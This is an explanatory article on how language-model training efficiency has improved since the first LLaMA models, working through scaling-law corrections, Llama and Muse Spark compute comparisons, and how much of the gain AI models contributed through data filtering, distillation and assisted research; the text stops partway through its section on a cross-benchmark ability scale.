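# How training efficiency has improved since the first LLaMA models, and how much of the gain comes from automated research

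## What training efficiency means and how it is measured

Training efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a language model for a given amount of training computation. It has risen quickly since Meta released the first LLaMA models in February 2023, and a developer could now match those models with a small fraction of the computation Meta used. The size of that fraction is disputed. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess that the computation needed for a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The author adds that this guess might change from one day to the next. The range is very wide, because over three years a factor of 2 compounds to 8 and a factor of 50 compounds to 125,000.

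It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from human researchers and how much from AI models. AI companies now use their own models throughout their research. If the models took over that research, each efficiency gain could help produce the next.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which usually run into the billions. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. An algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. The loss measures how bad the predictions are by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability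 the model gave to each correct token. A loss of 2 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because text is not perfectly predictable.

Researchers count the cost of all this in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions and multiplications. The standard estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes through a model with N parameters, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes a second pass, backwards through the model, at about twice the cost, or 4N. That gives 6N per token. For a training text of D tokens, the training compute is therefore

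C ≈ 6ND.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The estimate is approximate. It omits part of the compute used for attention, the step that lets tokens in a passage influence one another, because that part was small for the models Kaplan and colleagues studied. They also left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, while later work counted every parameter. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes this mismatch. For models that send each token through only part of the network, N must be the number of active parameters, the ones a given token uses. C covers only the final training run, so it excludes failed runs, small experiments and any compute another model used to write some of the training text.

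### Efficiency gain and effective compute

Plotting ability against the logarithm of training compute gives a rising line for a fixed recipe (architecture, optimizer, data and settings). A better recipe shifts the line to the left because the developer needs less compute to reach the same ability. The efficiency gain is the size of this shift, expressed as a factor. If the old recipe needs 9 units of compute to reach some level and the new one needs 3, the gain is a factor of 3. Most researchers call the growth of this factor over time algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI points out that the name is a bit misleading because better data also shifts the line, perhaps more than better algorithms do.

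Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference recipe. Suppose a company trains its next model with 4 times as much compute and a recipe 3 times as efficient. The old recipe would have needed 4 × 3 = 12 times the compute to do as well, so the company's effective compute has grown twelvefold. Ability rises with the logarithm of compute, so the extra compute accounts for 56% of the improvement and the better recipe for 44%.

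By the same arithmetic, estimates of the gain depend heavily on how much extra compute improves ability. If the line is ability = k ln C + b, where C is compute and k measures how much ability rises with it, then a recipe that raises b by Δb has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(Δb/k). For the same improvement in test scores, a Δb of 0.22, the gain is about 3 if k is 0.2 and about 9 if k is 0.1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes this dependence in its own estimates, where a smaller apparent effect of compute means that more of the observed improvement is attributed to efficiency.

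All of this assumes that the new line is parallel to the old one. If it is steeper, the gain depends on scale and means little unless the report of it also states the amount of compute at which it holds.

### Compute-optimal training, and why overtraining hides gains

A budget of C leaves the developer with a choice, since 6ND comes out the same for a large model that reads little and a small model that reads a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, set out to find the best split. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a scaling law to the results:

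L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss after training. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added because the model has a finite number of parameters (N), and B/D^β is the loss added because it was trained on a finite amount of text (D).

Their published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the positions and colours of dots in one of the paper's figures, and refitted the formula. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for their own flagship model. The cause was mundane: a fitting program that had stopped too early. The corrected version is

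L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366,

and it gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods in the original paper.

That ratio comes from minimising L while holding 6ND fixed, and a model that follows it is compute-optimal. At the minimum, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens lower the loss by the same amount, which means αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for the best N and D shows that the ratio D/N changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the derivation and shows that the best ratio hardly changes, because α and β are nearly equal and the exponent is therefore close to zero. With the corrected constants, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the ratio by only about 16%.

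Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea on a large model. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same amount of compute, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%. They also changed the optimizer and adjusted how text is split into tokens, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Under the corrected formula, a compute-optimal model would match Gopher with about half the compute, a twofold efficiency gain that comes only from dividing compute differently between model size and training data.

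The table applies the corrected constants to both models and to another pair that shows the effect of departing from the optimum in the other direction.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND, FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
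| Overtrained example | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.02 |
| Compute-optimal model with the same loss | 34 billion | 0.64 trillion | 19 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.105 | 0.100 | 2.02 |

The 8-billion-parameter model takes about 5.5 times as much compute to train as its 34-billion-parameter equivalent, but less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers deliberately go far beyond it to get a small model that takes less compute to run. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, so the 8-billion-parameter model needs about a quarter of the compute per token. After about 11 trillion tokens of use, which a popular service can reach, this saving offsets the extra training compute. Meta took this approach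 with its LLaMA models.

Overtraining makes commercial sense, but it distorts measurements of training efficiency. If a developer finds a recipe 5.5 times as efficient and, in the same year, switches from compute-optimal models to ones as overtrained as the example, the compute used to reach a given loss stays the same. An outsider comparing the two models would find no progress. A comparison can also overstate progress if the older model had a poor balance of parameters and training data, as Gopher did, because part of the measured gain then comes from correcting that mistake.

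The figure of 5.5 is approximate because it extrapolates the formula to fifteen trillion tokens, thirty times more than any model in the original experiments was trained on. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits the data it was derived from well, but that its predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated in compute.

### How researchers estimate the gain

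Companies do not publish what it would cost to retrain their old models with their current recipes, so outsiders have to estimate the efficiency gain indirectly.

In many studies, researchers collect the training compute, release date and ability of past models and fit a statistical formula that predicts ability from compute and date. They attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better recipes. Epoch AI did this in 2024 with 231 language models. Compute and recipes improved over the same years, so it is hard to separate their effects using the data, and the result depends heavily on the assumed formula. Epoch AI tried dozens of formulas and got a wide range of rates. Some of the assumptions are plainly false, such as that every company has an equally good recipe at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption alone could bias the result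 in either direction, and Epoch AI accepts in its essay that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than one such study estimated.

A simpler approach is to pick a level of ability, find the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and measure how fast that compute falls. This needs fewer assumptions, but each trend line is based on only a handful of models, so an accident of timing can badly distort it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that is a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times. When a model owes its performance to a stronger one, the approach can also leave out the stronger model's training compute.

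The method closest to the definition is to train models with the old and new recipes over a range of compute budgets and measure the horizontal distance between the two curves. It is the only method that isolates the effect of a single change. It can miss effects that appear only at scale, because almost nobody outside the largest companies can afford big enough runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) inferred gains for models of 10²³ FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸, a hundred thousand times lower, and its gains at small budgets are far below those it infers for large ones.

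Post-training makes efficiency hard for anyone to measure, because developers seldom disclose how much compute it uses. In this later stage, they train the model further, for example on worked answers or on problems with checkable solutions. Benchmarks also bias the measurement, because preparing a model for the test makes its training look more efficient than it is.

### What part AI plays in a gain

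If a training recipe is correctly measured as three times as efficient as the last, AI may have contributed to the gain by supplying training data, assisting a human researcher, or doing the research itself.

Data work is the easiest AI contribution to mistake for automated research. Developers use existing models to write training text, filter web pages, and produce answers for a smaller model to imitate, a method called distillation. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a compressed copy of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities for about 3% of the compute used to train the original. But people had the idea, chose the model to copy and ran the training. Distilling the strongest existing model, say one that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, gives models that need less compute for the same ability but no better ones, and the notion of effective compute starts to break down at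 this limit. An AI system would be doing research on data if it decided what data to make, tested the result and revised the plan. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists generating and filtering pre-training data among the tasks that companies are close to handing over entirely, but classes this as executing work, separate from setting its direction.

An AI assistant writes code, launches runs and tabulates results while a person decides what is worth trying. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a similar division. It reports that Anthropic's Claude models could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. Such help can speed up research a great deal, but the pace still depends on how many people are available to direct the work and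 how good their judgement is.

Research is fully automated only when an AI system chooses the question, designs and runs the experiments, interprets the results and decides what to do next. Real cases tend to stop just short of this. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model, uses the same distinction to separate levels four and five of its five-level scale. At level four, an AI system plans and executes within objectives that people define, and at level five it also identifies the objectives.

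Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At 2 AI assists, at 3 it collaborates, at 4 it leads and at 5 it is autonomous. Under Epoch AI's definition of "leads", a person still corrects the course and approves the output. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe that share as work completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision, but Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's qualification that Claude was not fully autonomous in any measured subset of the work.

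## The LLaMA series compared, from 2023 to Muse Spark

Between February 2023 and April 2025, Meta released four generations of language models and published their parameter counts, training tokens and test scores. (Meta wrote the first generation as LLaMA and the later ones as Llama.) These figures are enough to estimate roughly how much compute each model took and whether the next one needed less for the same ability. The answer depends heavily on which two models are compared. One natural comparison shows no gain and another shows a seventeenfold gain, but both need correcting.

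The figures below for the first two generations come from *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). The Llama 3 figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the copy of Meta's model card on Microsoft's *Meta-Llama-3-8B* page. The score of the 405-billion-parameter model and the Llama 4 figures come from the copy of a later card on NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* page. Training compute is 6 × active parameters × tokens. All the MMLU scores are for base models, which have had only pre-training.

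| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Base MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 63.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.6% |
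| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 85.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 17 billion (of 109) | about 40 trillion | about 2,400 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 79.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 17 billion (of 400) | about 22 trillion | about 1,300 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 85.5% |

Differences of a point or less mean little here. When Meta retested Llama 2 70B for the Llama 3 model card, its score rose from 68.9% to 69.7%.

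### What Meta changed each time

The first LLaMA was a fairly conventional transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, with three modifications that other groups had already published. All the training text was public. Two-thirds came from the web archive Common Crawl and 15% from C4, another filtered web collection. The rest was code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and Stack Exchange posts. Training the largest model took 2,048 NVIDIA A100 chips about 21 days.

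Meta trained the smaller models for an unusually long time because it wanted models that would be cheap to run. Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, but Touvron and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. Meta trained the 65-billion-parameter model on 21 tokens per parameter, close to the compute-optimal ratio.

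LLaMA 65B was a slightly weak starting point on MMLU. A year earlier, DeepMind's Chinchilla had scored 4 points higher with almost the same compute. The LLaMA team suspected that the cause was a shortage of books and academic papers. They had used 177 gigabytes of these, while DeepMind and Google had used up to 2 terabytes of books. Some of Meta's later progress on this benchmark may therefore come from catching up on data that competitors already had.

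Llama 2 kept the tokenizer and most of the architecture. Meta cleaned the data more thoroughly, changed the mix to favour factual sources, trained on 40% more tokens and doubled the length of text the model can handle. It also gave the larger models grouped-query attention, so they need less memory to run.

The efficiency gain from LLaMA to Llama 2 looks small. In the first generation, going from 33 to 65 billion parameters on the same number of tokens doubled the compute and raised the MMLU score by 5.6 points. Llama 2 70B scored 5.5 points above LLaMA 65B, so the old recipe would have needed about twice LLaMA 65B's compute to match it. Meta used 1.53 times as much, which implies that efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.3 in five months. This estimate relies on one benchmark and an extrapolation from two models.

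For Llama 3, Meta changed the data far more than the network. It used more than seven times as much text and filtered it with new classifiers. The final mix was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. To choose the mix, Meta trained small models on several candidates, used scaling laws to predict how a large model trained on each would perform, and tested the best candidate on a larger model. Meta also expanded the tokenizer's vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 entries. This raised the average length of an English token from 3.17 to 3.94 characters, so the same training compute covered 24% more text.

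For its 405-billion-parameter model, Meta fitted its own scaling law to training runs of between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. Extrapolated to almost four thousand times the compute of the largest run, the law gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta followed the law closely for this model but deliberately ignored it for the two smaller ones.

Llama 4 was a bigger change. Meta switched to a mixture-of-experts design, trained on images and video as well as text, and did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory than the usual 16-bit ones. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) also describes a new method, MetaP, for choosing learning rates and similar settings that carry over between models of different sizes.

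### Llama 3 8B against Llama 2 70B

Llama 3 8B came out nine months after Llama 2 70B and is nearly as good on MMLU. The two took similar amounts of compute to train, 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 8B and 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama 2 70B. People often cite the pair as a sign of enormous progress because the newer model is almost nine times smaller, but Meta trained it on 7.5 times as much text. Taken at face value, the newer recipe used 14% less compute and produced a slightly worse model.

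That reading ignores overtraining. Judging what the recipe could do requires estimating how much compute a model with a better balance of size and data would have needed. The estimate can use the scaling law as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, which has a size penalty of 482/N^0.348 and a data penalty of 2085/D^0.366.

The first step of the calculation is to put each model's parameters and tokens into the formula and add up the two penalties. The second is to find the compute-optimal model with the same total. At the optimum the data penalty is 0.95 times the size penalty, so the total determines both penalties, and these give the numbers of tokens and parameters. For Llama 2 70B the total is 0.147, of which the size penalty would be 0.0756 at the optimum. That gives N = (482/0.0756)^(1/0.348), or about 87 billion parameters. The third step is to divide one compute-optimal budget by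 the other.

| | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Size penalty | 0.081 | 0.173 |
| Data penalty | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| Total | 0.147 | 0.205 |
| Parameters of the compute-optimal equivalent | 87 billion | 34 billion |
| Tokens of the compute-optimal equivalent | 1.58 trillion | 0.64 trillion |
| Compute of the compute-optimal equivalent | 8.3 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Compute Meta used | 8.4 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |

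Llama 2 70B was almost balanced, so the correction barely changes its compute figure. Llama 3 8B took 5.5 times as much compute as a balanced model with the same predicted loss. If the two models are equally capable, Meta's recipe became 8.3/1.3, or about 6.3 times, more efficient in nine months. This is an original estimate based on Meta's published figures, and neither Meta nor Besiroglu and colleagues give one.

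This estimate is probably a little high, because Llama 3 8B is slightly less capable than Llama 2 70B. In Meta's own side-by-side test, Llama 3 8B scored 66.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 69.7%. Llama 2 13B scored 53.8% on the same test, and its compute-optimal equivalent by the formula is 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. By interpolation between the two Llama 2 models, the old recipe would have needed about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to score 66.6%, which makes the gain 4.2.

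The estimated gain may also be too high because the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters may have risen. Meta's scaling law put the optimum at 41 tokens per parameter for the 405-billion-parameter model's budget, and its exponent implies about 30 at the budgets considered here, compared with just under 20 from the refitted formula. With 30 as the optimum, a model with 1,875 tokens per parameter is slightly less overtrained, so the penalty for overtraining drops from 5.5 to 4.0 and the gain from 6.3 to 4.7. Together, the two adjustments reduce the gain to about 3.

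The weakest part of the calculation is the data penalty. The runs behind the formula used at most 500 billion tokens, while Llama 3 used 15 trillion. Even within the range of those runs, the constant 2,085 has a standard error of 1,293. If Llama 3 8B's data penalty were zero, the estimate of 6.3 would fall to 2.5, and if the penalty were twice the formula's value, the estimate would rise to 14. The formula's form is also open to doubt. *Skaling* (2026) tested it on a large set of training runs and found that its error when extrapolated to more data was more than twice that of a newer scaling law. So overtraining almost certainly hid a substantial gain in the raw figures, but "sixfold" is only a rough central estimate.

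The problem with MMLU is that a little well-chosen data can change a small model's score a lot. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a similar effect on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8k and MATH. When Meta added the benchmarks' training questions to the last phase of pre-training, Llama 3 8B improved by 24.0% on GSM8k and 6.4% on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly changed. Meta kept such questions out of the final-phase data for the released models, but a quarter of the Llama 3 training mix was still mathematics and reasoning. If efficiency is measured by exam scores, training on more exam-like data will look like progress.

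### Maverick against Llama 3.1 405B

The second comparison has the opposite problem, because the raw figures overstate the gain. Llama 4 Maverick came out nine months after Llama 3.1 405B and used about a seventeenth of the training compute, yet it scored 85.5% on MMLU, against 85.2% for the older model. Maverick also scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same exam (62.9% to 61.6%), and on MATH (61.2% to 53.5%), but lower on a multilingual reading test.

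Part of the explanation is the mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many parallel blocks called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. In Maverick, these layers alternate with dense ones. Each has 128 experts plus a shared expert, and every token goes to the shared expert and one of the 128. Maverick therefore stores 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion per token, and training compute depends on the 17 billion.

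Meta reports that this design gives a better model than a dense one for the same number of training FLOP, so the saving is real. However, the chips must hold all 400 billion parameters in memory, and they probably also run less efficiently. Meta reported about 400 trillion operations per second on each H100 chip for the 405-billion-parameter model, which implies roughly 26 million chip-hours for the whole run. NVIDIA's copy of the model card lists 2.38 million chip-hours for Maverick, so the saving in chip time is about elevenfold.

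If Meta's recipe had become seventeen times more efficient across the board, Llama 4 Scout should show a similar gain, but its results don't suggest one. Meta released Scout on the same day as Maverick, with the same 17 billion active parameters, and trained it on nearly twice as many tokens, which took 1.8 times as much compute. Yet Scout scored 6 points lower on MMLU. Its 79.6% is practically the same as the 79.3% of Llama 3.1 70B, an updated version of Llama 3 70B, though Scout used about two-thirds of the compute. Scout did better than the 70B model on other tests, including MATH, where it scored 50.3% against 41.6%.

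Two known differences could explain the gap between them. Maverick has 400 billion parameters in total, almost four times Scout's 109 billion, so it can store more of the facts that help on MMLU. Meta also distilled Maverick from Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model with 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total, and reports that this improved its scores substantially. The published figures do not separate the two effects. In its announcement, Meta also says in general terms that both smaller models benefited from Behemoth, but it describes the method only for Maverick.

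In this kind of distillation, the model learns from both the actual next token and the probabilities that the larger model, the teacher, gave to every possible next token. The probabilities carry much more information than the token alone. Meta changed the weighting of these two targets during training. For most of the text, Meta took the probabilities from Behemoth's own pre-training run, a method known as codistillation. For text that Behemoth had not already processed, Meta had to run it separately.

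Maverick's 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't include any compute from Behemoth, its teacher model. How much to include is partly a matter of accounting, but any reasonable choice changes the total substantially. At 2 operations per active parameter, computing Behemoth's probabilities for one token takes 5.8 × 10¹¹ operations, more than five times the 1.0 × 10¹¹ needed to train Maverick on that token. Including Behemoth's probabilities for all 22 trillion tokens would raise Maverick's total to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reduce its gain over the 405-billion-parameter model from seventeenfold to about 2.5-fold.

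Maverick's total could also include the compute for training its teacher, Behemoth. At 30 trillion tokens, the approximate size of the Llama 4 data mix, Behemoth would take 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had used less than that on Behemoth when Maverick came out, because Behemoth was still in training. One argument for the lower figure is that Meta was training Behemoth anyway, so Maverick took little extra compute. This argument would be stronger if Behemoth had become a product. According to *Llama 4*, a researcher's page of notes on the series, Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly, which leaves the smaller models as the main thing the company got from its compute.

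Maverick shows that a developer who already had a very large model could make a second model that matched Llama 3.1 405B with a seventeenth of the compute, but not that a developer starting from nothing in April 2025 could do the same.

### Muse Spark

On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the group had spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training methods and could now match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta credited changes to the architecture, optimization and data selection.

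This number comes from a better method than comparing two finished models. The group trained a series of small models with the new recipe, fitted a scaling law to them, and compared the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. This avoids comparing a small overtrained model with a large balanced one, so overtraining need not distort the result.

If the statement holds at Maverick's level of performance, the new recipe can reach that level with less than 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is under half of what Meta used for LLaMA 65B, and the resulting model would score 22 points higher on MMLU. It is also about 170 times less than Llama 3.1 405B took in 2024. This last figure multiplies a seventeenfold reduction by a tenfold one, and it is less certain than either because the seventeenfold reduction leaves out the compute used for Behemoth.

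The tenfold part is also uncertain. The text of the announcement does not give the size of the small models, the benchmark, or the level of performance at which Meta compared the recipes. If the gain depends on scale, a figure from small models may overstate or understate the gain for large ones. It also matters whether the new recipe used another model's outputs. If it did, the compute used to produce them may again be missing. If it did not, the comparison is unfair to the new recipe, because Maverick had Behemoth's help and its figure does not include the compute for that help.

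Outsiders cannot check the ratio from the released model. *Life After Llama*, a news article on the launch, lists Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed, so the disclosures used for the table above end with Llama 4. Outsiders can still test the model's ability. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, judged that Muse Spark had closed the gap to the leading models in one release, though it still trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 1,427 points to 1,676 on GDPval-AA, a test of office-style work. These results are good evidence that the new methods work, but they don't show how much compute the methods save.

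It is also unclear how much of the tenfold gain was new to the industry. Llama 4 had disappointed, so part of the improvement could be Meta adopting methods its competitors already knew. Meta does say that Muse Spark is significantly more efficient than the leading base models it could compare it with, but does not say in the text by how much.

VentureBeat mistakenly attributed the tenfold saving in pre-training to "thought compression", an effect Meta saw in later training. Meta penalized the model for long reasoning, and the model learned to solve problems with fewer tokens, which reduces the compute needed to answer a question.

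### Who produced the gains

One can look up who invented most of the methods in Llama 3. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in its V3 model. For each innovation, Barnett went back to the original paper and added up the compute for all the models in its experiments. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, and wanted to know whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting researchers' access to compute.

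The list records human research. Barnett traces each of the 36 entries to a research paper, and 29 came from industry and seven from universities. The oldest is a 2014 technique for scheduling work on graphics chips, and the newest is from December 2024. Some of the later researchers may have had help from AI with their code, but the list contains no sign that an AI system chose a question or ran a study.

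Most of the innovations also took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the original transformer used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine innovations needed a negligible amount, usually because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be proven to work without training a model, although some required thousands of chips for a short test. The entries in Barnett's table add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 4% of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

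Barnett could count only published experiments, so this total leaves out failed ideas, early tests and follow-up studies at larger scale. He therefore treats his figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The innovations could have required less than that, because researchers with less compute would probably have been more careful with it.

Leaving out the negligible cases, the compute per innovation rose by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the capacity of the hardware rose by a factor of 2.14 a year. The price of compute fell by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were spending more. Of the eight innovations dated 2024, seven took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP each, over a thousand times as much as the transformer did.

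Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. Limiting each project to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of his list. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. The innovations that needed more compute matter more for automated research. If his trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s, and AI systems will need that compute just as human researchers do. Many past innovations needed little compute, but that is weak evidence that the next ones will too, especially as he counted innovations without measuring how much each one helped.

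That last gap is serious for the LLaMA series. Only four of the 36 entries concern data and tokenization, yet Meta attributes the improvement from Llama 2 to Llama 3 mainly to better and more diverse data and to larger training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the architecture as barely different from those of the two earlier generations. A catalogue of published techniques misses much of the data work, which consists of cleaning, sorting and testing text inside a company.

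An AI model made an identifiable contribution to selecting the training data. For the first LLaMA, Meta filtered web pages with a simple classifier trained to tell pages cited on Wikipedia from random ones, so the standard of quality came indirectly from Wikipedia's editors. For Llama 3, Meta's researchers described what they wanted in a document and had the chat version of Llama 2 judge whether each page in a sample met that description. Running Llama 2 on the whole web would have been too expensive, so they used its judgements to train a much smaller model, DistilRoBERTa, which then scored every document. They built the filters for code and mathematical reasoning in the same way, and used another classifier based on Llama 2 to rank text in other languages.

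Llama 2 did work that would have taken people an impractical amount of reading, and that work bore directly on what Meta considers the main source of the gain. But Llama 2 only supplied data. Meta's staff decided to try model-based filtering, wrote the criteria, tested different versions of the filters and chose which to use. It is unknown how much of the roughly sixfold gain came from Llama 2's labels. Measuring that would require training the same model on text filtered with and without them, and Meta reports no such comparison.

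Meta's own models played a larger part in Llama 4, mostly after pre-training. Meta used Llama models to grade worked examples by difficulty and discarded more than half as too easy, and for Behemoth it discarded 95%. During reinforcement learning, where a model learns from attempts at problems, Meta alternated between training Maverick and using it to pick out problems that were still hard enough. These steps don't affect the base-model scores in the table, but distillation from Behemoth does. This distillation is the largest contribution by an AI model in the series, and it required no research ability, since Behemoth only predicted the next token.

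Automated research could have mattered most for Muse Spark, because Meta rebuilt the recipe between mid-2025 and April 2026, after everything in Barnett's catalogue. In the launch announcement, Meta credits changes in architecture, optimization and data, but does not say whether AI agents helped find them.

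## Three LLaMA families used as a yardstick

Comparing two models at a time gives erratic answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and three co-authors from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, instead placed 179 models on one ability scale. The team used families of LLaMA models to measure how much ability increases with extra compute, and attributed the remaining improvement to better recipes. They concluded that the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls about sixfold a year. That figure depends on the slope of ability against compute, which they estimated from just twelve models.

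### Putting 179 models on one scale

A benchmark separates models only while their scores are well away from the top and the bottom. An exam that was useful in 2023 may be too easy for every leading model of 2025, so old and new models have few informative tests in common. The team collected 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations of model and benchmark, and assumed that each score follows the same formula:

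score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the model's ability (not compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The formula can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on both. Suppose an easy benchmark has D = 0 and α = 1. A model that scores 73% on it must have an ability of 1, and a model that scores 88% must have an ability of 2. If these two models score 27% and 50% on a harder benchmark, that benchmark must have D = 2 and α = 1. A newer model that was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 73% must then have an ability of 3.

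Real scores are noisy, so the team fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That left 253 numbers to estimate (179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus the 2 fixed values). They dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

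The fitted formula misses a typical score by about 10 percentage points. It puts GPT-4 at 1.62, GPT-4.5 at 2.08 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year, and this pace stays similar when the benchmarks change. In 100 trials with random subsets of the benchmarks, the median pace was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

### Separating compute from the recipe

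The team then related ability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b.

As before, k measures how much ability rises with compute, and a better recipe has a higher b.

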